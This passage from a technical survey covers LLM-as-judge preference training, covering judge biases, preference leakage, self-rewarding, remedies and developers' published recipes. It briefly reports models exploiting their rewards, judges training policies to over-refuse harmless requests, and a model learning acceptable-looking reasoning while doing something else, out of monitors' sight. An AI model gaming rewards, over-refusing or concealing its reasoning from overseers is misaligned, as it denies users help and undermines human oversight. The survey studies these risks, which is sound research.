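| Pairs | Judge | Policy | Trained on verdicts | Trained on probe labels | Trained on human labels |
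|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 7B | 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar | 7B | 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 7B | 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 9B | 1.5B | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 7B | 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

On LLMBar, the judge's verdicts were right 53% of the time. The smaller policy trained on them scored 46.3% on 80 test pairs, which is no better than guessing but not reliably worse. On RewardBench 2, using the judge's labels instead of human labels lowered the score by 2 to 5 points. The loss therefore depends heavily on the pairs, and LLMBar's were chosen to mislead judges.

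These figures measure how well the policy ranks answers. They don't show how its own answers changed, and a policy can rank well while writing badly. The human-labelled runs may also have learned a shortcut, since always picking the shorter answer scores almost 80% on LLMBar. Still, the experiment shows clearly that a judge's errors can prevent DPO from learning what people chose.

### Preference leakage

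Training and evaluation errors can also hide each other. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term for inflated scores that occur because the judge is related to the LLM that generated the training data. The student model learns features of the generator's answers, such as style and format, that a related judge tends to favor. This can happen even if the judge has never seen the test answers, so checking for duplicated test questions won't reveal the problem.

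In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The team fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the original three LLMs judge the fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

The leakage score compares a student's win rate from its related judge with the average of the related and unrelated judges' win rates. If the related judge gives a student a 60% win rate and the unrelated judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the related judge's rate is 20% higher than that average. The published score averages this percentage difference over the two students in a comparison.

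For Mistral students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini, the team varied how closely each judge was related to the data generator:

| Relationship between generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's answers, same prompts for the new student | 19.3% |
| The same, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
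| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The two inheritance rows matter for open datasets because a developer may train on answers from a small open model without knowing that it learned from GPT-4o, then choose GPT-4o as the judge, thinking it neutral. In this test, putting another model in between barely reduced the leakage. The leakage score also rose with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

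Leakage doesn't appear in every pair of models. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 served as the generators and judges, the leakage score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. All the large scores in the main experiment came from comparisons that included Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither favours its own student over the other's. If so, a judge from a different company than the generator isn't necessarily independent of it.

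The scores above come from SFT, where the student imitates the generator's text. The leakage score was much lower, at 5.2%, when the generator only labelled pairs of answers for DPO. A plausible reason is that a label only indicates which of two existing answers is better, while with an example answer the student learns from the generator's style at every token. Preference labels from an LLM seem much less prone to leakage than answers written by it, although the comparison covers only one student and one pair of judges.

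Even 5.2% leakage is enough to distort a comparison. At an average win rate of 50%, the related judge gives 52.6% and the unrelated judge 47.4%. In *RLTHF*, the difference between training on GPT-4o's labels and on the original human labels was only 1.8 points on dialogue. Leakage of this size could have reversed that result if GPT-4o had also judged the trained models, but *RLTHF* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. UltraFeedback's lead in Ivison and colleagues' comparison is more exposed to leakage because GPT-4 was both labeller and judge.

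Repeated development makes this problem worse when one model family both labels and evaluates. A developer tries several datasets or settings, keeps the one the judge scores highest, and labels the next round with the same judge. Scores can rise at every step because the policy matches the judge's preferences more closely. Evaluating with a judge from the same family can't reveal this, since it shares those preferences.

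Li and colleagues looked for signs of leakage on a public leaderboard. On average, the Vicuna models, which learned partly from GPT-4-related data, ranked 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where humans vote. This evidence is weak, and less convincing than the controlled experiments, because it covers only three models and the two rankings use different prompts.

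The judges identified their students' answers with only around chance accuracy, but a small BERT classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time. To find out which features mattered, the team had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. With GPT and Gemini as the judges, removing stylistic features cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. Rewriting may also have made the answers more alike in other ways, so these figures don't perfectly isolate the effects of style and formatting. Leakage was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on subjective ones, where preference training is most useful.

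### Labels beyond the judge's competence

A judge without the usual biases can still choose the wrong answer. Labeling safety requires understanding what someone could do with an answer, and sometimes a particular developer's policy. On PKU-Safe, a set of safety comparisons, Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges agreed with the human labels 60.8% of the time, averaged over both answer orders. Part of the shortfall may come from the labels, since people often disagree about safety too. Still, if a judge mistakes alarming words for dangerous content, it will prefer refusals to harmless answers and train the policy to over-refuse.

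Factual errors are harder to catch because a false answer may look the same as a true one. On JudgeBench, which contains difficult pairs with objectively right and wrong answers, the judges averaged 54.5%. The probe of their activations scored 54% to 55%, compared with 84.6% on LLMBar. A plausible explanation is that the judges represented useful information on LLMBar that didn't determine their verdicts, while on JudgeBench many lacked the information. A better prompt could help only in the first case.

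Giving the judge a correct answer to compare against doesn't always prevent errors. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi used Llama 3.1 8B to judge answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. Its agreement with human consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.36. The two human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.69.

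A related limit appears when the policy's answers become better than the judge's own. An LLM can sometimes recognise good work that it couldn't produce, for instance by checking each step of a proof. But if a judge shares a common misconception, it will consistently prefer an answer that repeats the misconception to one that corrects it. The policy then learns to give the wrong answer, even if it could give the right one before training. For mathematics and code, developers can avoid this by checking the result with a program. For open questions, they need a person with the relevant knowledge or a judge that can look up the facts.

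LLM judges can also be led to reward answers with no useful content.

### When the policy judges itself

In self-rewarding training, the policy labels its own answers. The judge can therefore improve along with the policy, without new human labels or a stronger model, but its mistakes can also build up from one round to the next.

In the length example, suppose each round starts from the previous round's policy and uses it as the new reference model. With β = 1 and a judge that puts the longer answer ahead by 0.3, every round makes the longer answer 1.35 times as likely relative to the shorter one. After five rounds, the longer answer's relative likelihood has grown by a factor of 4.5. Training on people's true preferences would instead have made the shorter answer 12 times as likely relative to the longer one.

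A fixed outside judge would cause the same growth, but self-judging adds two problems. The bias can change as training changes the judge. The policy and judge also share gaps in knowledge, so the judge is likely to approve of the errors the policy tends to make. Kim and Choi (*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) found that a judge's hidden preferences can reach a student through scores alone when the judge is the student's own base model, but detected no transfer with a judge from another model family.

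Self-rewarding training is safest when something outside the model can correct it, such as a program that checks some answers or regular human labels. Without an outside check, a rising self-assigned score could mean better answers, a more lenient judge, or both.

### How much the remedies help

The table lists effects measured in the work above and in *FairJudge* (2026), in which Yang, Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to resist common biases. The rows come from different tests, so the improvements aren't directly comparable in size.

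| Remedy | What improved | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over both orders | Agreement with human labels, 50 judges | 57.7% | 62.5% | Mukherjee and Sitaram |
| Telling the judge to ignore length and position | Agreement with human labels, 6 judges | 56.8% | 61.7% | Mukherjee and Sitaram |
| Probe trained on 256 human labels | Agreement with human labels, the same 6 judges | 56.8% | 68.2% | Mukherjee and Sitaram |
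| Adjusting ratings towards a consensus of judges | Correlation with human rankings | 0.65 | 0.81 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Calibrating on a held-out set | Excess errors in favour of related models | 17.8 | 7.3 | Li and colleagues |
| Training the judge | Agreement with human labels | 69.6% | 76.8% | Yang and colleagues |

Order swapping, which means judging each pair in both orders, is simple and usually worth the second model call. Averaging over both orders improved agreement on seven of Mukherjee and Sitaram's eight benchmarks. On LLMBar it lowered agreement from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had been masking some of the length bias. Discarding pairs with inconsistent verdicts doesn't remove length bias either, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer picks the same one in both orders.

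*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used such a filter before DPO and kept 307 of 382 pairs. The first run trained a version of Qwen3-0.6B on 89 of them. In a blind evaluation, the trained model won 18 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4. This shows that filtered labels can be useful for training, but not how much the filter contributed.

**Prompts and rubrics** have mixed results. The instruction in the table raised average agreement by about 5 points, but on LLMBar and RewardBench 2 the judges remained at least 17 points behind the probe. Hou and colleagues' instruction about length changed almost no verdicts. A detailed rubric may work better than a warning. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gave six judges a rubric that emphasised correctness and relevance, and the judges marked factual errors down sharply and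 gave lower scores to needlessly long answers. Feng and colleagues had judges write their own rubrics first, which reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1%. That doesn't show the judges became more accurate, because a judge can apply a bad rubric consistently.

**Panels** of judges help most when their members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if they share all their errors. Feng and colleagues found that panels improved consistency by up to 15%. Zhang and colleagues' method adjusts each judge's ratings towards the group's consensus. On their own dataset, this narrowed the range of self-preference from between −21% and +56% to between −15% and +4%. They acknowledge that if most of the judges favour long answers, the consensus will too. They tested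 the method on rankings of finished models, not on labels for training.

**Calibration** estimates a judge's bias on one set of examples and corrects its later scores. Li and colleagues tested five remedies for leakage with GPT-4 as the judge, on human-labelled pairs that included answers from models that had learned from it. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model, minus how often it made the opposite mistake. Calibration with a held-out set cut this from 17.8 to 7.3. Asking GPT-4 to reason first lowered it to 15.6, while prompting, paraphrasing and automatic calibration all raised it slightly. The correction depends on the quality of the held-out set, and may need repeating when the policy starts producing a different kind of answer.

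**Training the judge** in three stages gave Yang and colleagues a gain of 7.2 points on a human-labelled test set. One stage used DPO to make the judge less sensitive to changes in order, length and formatting. Without that stage, agreement was still 75.7%, so most of the gain came from learning to judge well in general. When Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter judge, however, its accuracy improved on RewardBench 2 but fell from 71.6% to 56.9% on safety. They hadn't tuned the settings, and a better training setup might have prevented the drop.

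**The probe** is the only remedy in the table with a measured effect on a trained policy. On LLMBar, it closed about 90% of the gap between verdicts and human labels for the smaller policy. Part of this gain came from surface features. Removing the influence of length and eight other features lowered the probe's accuracy on LLMBar from 84.6% to 68.6%, which was still far better than the verdicts. A probe trained on pairs where short answers usually win could therefore mislead on other data. The probe also requires access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

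Mukherjee and Sitaram also show that removing a bias may not be enough to improve a judge. When they deleted a direction in the judges' activations that represented length, the length bias disappeared, but agreement with human labels didn't improve.

**Human audits** can distinguish random from systematic errors if the developer sorts the disagreements by type, since an overall agreement rate of 80% could result from either kind. In the length example, the judge chose the longer answer 57% of the time and people chose it 38% of the time. An audit of 100 such pairs would probably reveal a difference this large, but detecting a 3-point bias would take more than 2,000 pairs.

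Ahmad and colleagues found that the examples in a judge's prompt can severely skew its verdicts. They tested the judge on 200 audited answers per dataset, changing only the examples. When three of the four examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers on one dataset, compared with 56.5% for the human consensus. It wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. When three of the four were rejections, it accepted 58%, close to the human figure. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only one set of examples was skewed towards acceptance, and that set also had a different mix of question types.

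Such leniency would weaken GRPO as well as inflate evaluation scores. If a judge independently accepted each of eight answers with 86% probability, it would accept all eight about 30% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. At 56.5%, this would happen about 1% of the time. Balancing the examples in the prompt takes almost no effort, and the audit would show whether it had worked.

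**Held-out human evaluation** tests the trained policy itself. The evaluators should not have supplied the training labels, and the prompts should be new. This catches leakage that a related judge would miss and faults that appeared only after the policy changed. It won't catch faults that people share with the judge, such as a liking for flattery. People are also inconsistent. Feng and colleagues' measure of inconsistency reached 0.332 for human evaluators on complex tasks, higher than the best LLM judges' rate on difficult cases.

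Human comparison is also slow. In Feng and colleagues' study, graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two answers of similar quality. At that pace, 1,000 comparisons would take about 173 hours and give a win rate with a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is enough to detect a 5-point lead, but not the 1.8-point lead in *RLTHF*.

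## What developers' published training recipes use

Llama 3 and Tülu 3, two well-documented open models from 2024, were both trained with DPO. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds of SFT and DPO. People compared answers from recent versions of the model, and a reward model picked good samples for SFT, but Meta didn't run PPO against the reward model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Tülu 3 in three stages: SFT, DPO on pairs labelled by an LLM judge, and PPO with verifiable rewards.

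Ai2 kept this order of stages in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025), but by Olmo 3 it had changed how it made the preference pairs and which reinforcement learning algorithm it used. Olmo 3 has a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

Other developers skip the preference stage. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, citing DeepSeek's first report on R1. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, using rules to check accuracy and format. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because the policy might learn to exploit one during large-scale training. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA outlines SFT, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, then distillation from several specialised teachers. In this last stage, the model being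 trained writes the answers and the teachers guide it token by token.

| Model | Order of stages | Optimiser after SFT | Source of answers and labels | Safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | SFT and DPO, six rounds | DPO | Answers from recent Llama versions, labels from people | Adversarial and borderline prompts in SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, checkable rewards | DPO, then PPO | Answers from many models, labels from an LLM judge, then programs | Safety prompts in SFT |
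| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Checkable rewards only | GRPO | Its own answers, scored by rules | None |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | SFT, DPO, checkable and judged rewards | DPO, then modified GRPO | Chosen answers from a large model and rejected ones from a small model, then its own answers, scored by programs and an LLM | 4% of SFT prompts, 6% of DPO prompts, no separate category in the last stage |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | The same, starting from Think's SFT model | The same | The same, plus pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | 5% of SFT prompts, 10% of DPO prompts, no separate category in the last stage |
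| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | SFT, checkable rewards, distillation | Reinforcement learning, then distillation | Answers from other models for SFT, then its own, guided by teachers | 135,000 SFT examples |

(The Olmo 3 safety shares are for the 7-billion-parameter Think model and for Instruct.)

Some current recipes use DPO as a middle stage. Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 do, but all three come from Ai2, so they are closer to one developer's habit than to three independent choices. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, adds Liquid AI's LFM2, which used DPO on semi-online data before a final round of training with checkable rewards. Training for SmolLM3, another open model, stopped after DPO. Lambert also lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family as using DPO, combined with a second offline loss, on data scored by a generative reward model. The later outline for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes no such stage.

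### Preference pairs without a judge

For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 built preference pairs for 200,000 prompts using two models of very different sizes. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen3 0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, wrote every rejected one. Ai2 assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so neither a person nor an LLM compared the two. The label is wrong whenever the smaller model gives the better answer, but that should be uncommon on hard questions because of the difference in size.

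The method, called delta learning, rests on the idea that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either one. *Olmo 3* tests this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered all ten scores and reduced the average to 64.5. DPO with the same answers as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected instead raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. Ai2 suspects that the chosen answers were worse than the SFT data the model had already seen, so imitating them was harmful, but that the model could still learn from how they differed from much worse ones.

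DPO also learns any other difference between the two models' answers. The larger model tends to write more, and in a fifth of the pairs its answer was at least 564 tokens longer. For Instruct, Ai2 kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by 100 tokens or less. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model did worse on mathematics after DPO than one trained without the limit, but better after reinforcement learning. Ai2 guesses that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer in that stage.

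Instruct also used pairs labelled by an LLM judge. Using a better judge and better answers for these pairs initially brought no improvement. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model. The two rows that begin with "plus" add changes to the row above.

| Preference data | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| The dataset from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer models' answers, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 |
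| Plus answers from weak models for every prompt | 56.3 |
| Plus always rejecting the worst answer | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 |

Ai2 had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and added more capable models to write the answers. It attributes the lack of progress to nearly all the answers now being good, which left little contrast within each pair. Deliberately making the rejected answers worse fixed this.

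Ai2 concludes that the two kinds of pair complement each other, but the evidence is weaker than the average scores suggest. Combining them raised the average score by 2.8 points over the size-based pairs alone. About 1.9 of those points came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was 1 point.

### What DPO adds before reinforcement learning

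*Olmo 3* tests whether reinforcement learning can make up for a missing DPO stage, in which case developers could drop DPO. The tests use the 7-billion-parameter Think model, and recipes that include reinforcement learning run it for 1,000 steps.

| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

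DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 points with it, so the two stages mostly improved different things. After reinforcement learning, the models with and without DPO scored about the same on mathematics of the kind used in that stage, but the DPO model kept its lead on AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning did little to improve scores.

Each figure comes from a single run, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap. When Ai2 extended the last stage of the 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, some scores were still rising at the end. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of human preferences, because none were used to make these pairs. It does show that DPO can teach reasoning, though it was invented for a different purpose.

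The larger models' scores after each training stage show what that stage contributes. AIME is a hard mathematics competition, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise constraints that a program can check.

| 32-billion-parameter model | Stage | AIME 2025 | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | SFT | 66.2 | 37.0 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| Think | DPO | 70.7 | 34.4 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
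| Think | Reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| Think | Longer reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 83.6 |
| Instruct | SFT | 8.2 | 29.7 | 42.2 | 92.1 |
| Instruct | DPO | 23.3 | 36.3 | 69.7 | 88.9 |
| Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 57.9 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 89.5 |

DPO greatly improved both models' AlpacaEval scores, but reinforcement learning then reversed part of the gain. After the longer run, the Think model was back at its SFT score. Developers who care about chat quality therefore can't assume that gains from the preference stage will survive the next stage. The effect was weaker in the smaller models, where Instruct lost 2.4 points and Think gained 1.5.

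In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA compared extending SFT from about three passes through the data to about five against using reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Reinforcement learning matched or beat the longer SFT in every area tested.

### Where safety training happens

These recipes use safety data mainly as SFT examples. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA started with 45,000 English examples. A model wrote the answers following a written policy assigned to each prompt. NVIDIA then translated the set into six languages, translated each example back into English to check it, and kept about 15,000 per language.

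Ai2 used about 90,000 safety prompts for the SFT stage of its 7-billion-parameter Think model and about 12,000 for DPO. For Instruct, the numbers were 110,000 and 27,000. Ai2 labelled the DPO pairs for these prompts by the same rules as the rest, so in the size-based pairs the larger Qwen3 model's answer was marked as preferred whether or not it was safer. This could explain why the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 after DPO. Qwen3 32B scored only 81.6 without reasoning, so DPO was training the policy towards a model less safe than itself. The explanation is uncertain, though, because the 7-billion-parameter version showed no such fall.

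The Think model's safety score rose by almost 15 points during the longer reinforcement learning run, although Ai2 lists no safety category among that stage's prompts. Some of the stage's general chat prompts came from Tülu 3's SFT data, which included safety prompts, so a few of those may have been used. Reasoning practice alone might also have helped the model apply what it had learned in SFT. The published scores aren't enough to separate these two possible causes.

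### GRPO has largely displaced PPO

Ai2 moved from PPO in Tülu 3 to a modified GRPO in Olmo 3. DeepSeek used GRPO for V3 and R1-Zero, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports using it for that model family. Open developers that publish detailed reports now usually use GRPO or a related algorithm for the last stage of training. That stage consists mostly of problems with checkable answers, so the change is weak evidence about which algorithm is better for learned preferences.

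Ai2 also made several changes to GRPO for *Olmo 3*, one of which was to stop dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight answers to a question are correct, the division roughly triples the advantages, taking the wrong answer's from −0.875 to −2.65. If four are correct, it only doubles them, from ±0.5 to ±1. Dividing therefore gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which are often the least useful.

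Ai2's bigger departure was to remove the KL penalty, which it says allows larger changes to the policy and did not cause over-optimisation or instability. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also describes training without a KL penalty, using CISPO, a later relative of GRPO. The objective that DPO and PPO share includes this penalty, so it no longer describes this stage of training.

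Removing the penalty is probably safer here than in ordinary preference training. Programs computed the rewards for about 80% of the prompts in the Think model's last stage, and they are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The remaining prompts were general chat, and the fall in AlpacaEval scores suggests that the policy may have been somewhat over-optimised.

Ai2 and NVIDIA both prefer to train on all kinds of task at once. When Ai2 trained a model only on precise instructions, its score on them rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Adding chat prompts scored by a judge prevented most of that fall. The model trained on the mix earned lower rewards in each area than models trained on that area alone, but it did as well or better on the benchmarks, which suggests that the specialised models had partly learned to exploit their rewards. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* also reports that joint training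 was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than NVIDIA's earlier method of training in separate stages.

### Who grades open-ended answers

In the last stage of *Olmo 3*'s training, Qwen3 32B scores each chat answer from 0 to 1, comparing it with a reference answer if there is one. Ai2 didn't train a separate reward model for this. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 also relied on models that score safety and helpfulness. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes training on checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage.

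LLM judges therefore now do some of the scoring that reward models used to do, but the reports don't show that judges with rubrics have generally replaced scalar reward models. Olmo 3's judge gives one overall score for quality rather than marking an answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. DeepSeek trained only R1-Zero without a learned reward model. For R1, the version meant for general use, it used reward models to score helpfulness and safety.

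A ready-made judge may not be independent of the training data. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers in Olmo 3's size-based pairs and later graded the policy's chat answers. Li and colleagues found inflated scores when a judge was related to the model that generated the training data, so a different judge in the last stage would have been a useful check.

### What closed developers disclose

Developers of closed models publish parts of their training methods, often those that are interesting as research or have gone wrong. OpenAI has given the formula that combines safety and helpfulness in GPT-5's reward, and after the GPT-4o update failed, it acknowledged having used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It has not published GPT-5's full sequence of training stages, how much each stage contributes, or the size and source of its preference data. Xu and colleagues observed in 2024 that ChatGPT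 and Claude used PPO, but without these details outsiders can't tell whether the leading closed models still do.

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that it hides the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, from automated graders during reinforcement learning. A grader that could read the reasoning would reward the model for reasoning that looked good. The model might then learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else, and people who monitor the reasoning for misconduct would lose a source of evidence.

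A grader that sees only the final answer can't penalize a correct answer reached by cheating. Hiding the reasoning from the grader also doesn't fully prevent rewards from changing how the model reasons, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer.

Open recipes also have gaps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce OLMo 2's training. The DPO settings could be matched to Ai2's logged run, but the reinforcement learning logs weren't public. Ai2's experiment names included learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, while its published commands used 5 × 10⁻⁷.

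Even a complete recipe rarely shows how much each dataset contributed. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* notes that most published recipes use a mixture of datasets and report only the combined result. It instead reports experiments that train the same starting model on each of five datasets separately. Training on software engineering tasks alone, for example, raised accuracy on SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of programming problems, from 86.9% to 92.1%. Similar experiments within a full modern recipe would help show how much each preference dataset contributes.

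### Why adoption is weak evidence

A developer may choose a method based on the hardware and software it has. In the last stage for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, Ai2 used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to train on them, and the training machines were still idle three-quarters of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days with Ai2's first version of the software, and a repeat took 6 days after a good deal of engineering. A team without such software could reasonably stop after DPO even if it expected reinforcement learning to give a better model.

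Cost also limits what developers test before choosing a recipe. Ai2 says its reinforcement learning experiments were too long and expensive to cover all the options. It tuned the data mixture on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the larger one. It also picked the Think model's DPO prompts from experiments on answers without long reasoning, which take much less computation. These shortcuts were sensible, but they mean that Ai2 didn't choose the final recipe through a full comparison.

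The available data can also determine the recipe. For Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, Ai2 used an LLM judge to label answers from many models. For Olmo 3 Think, it needed models whose full reasoning was public, and too few existed to supply a varied pool. This was one reason it paired a large Qwen3 model with a small one. Licences can also limit which data developers use. NVIDIA wanted a public set of more than 97,000 research examples for the SFT stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra, but could use only about 21,700 after removing those not cleared for commercial use.

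Developers also copy one another. Ai2, for example, cites common practice as a reason for dropping the KL penalty, so each new report that omits the penalty is weaker evidence for dropping it than an independent test would be.

Finally, a method can work better in one recipe than in another. Lambert thinks DPO works well in recipes like Olmo 3's, which train on answers from many different teacher models, and that it may help less in cleaner recipes. If he is right, a developer whose SFT data come from a single strong model may not get the 2.2 points that DPO added to Olmo 3. Running Ai2's four-way comparison on a model trained on such data would test this.
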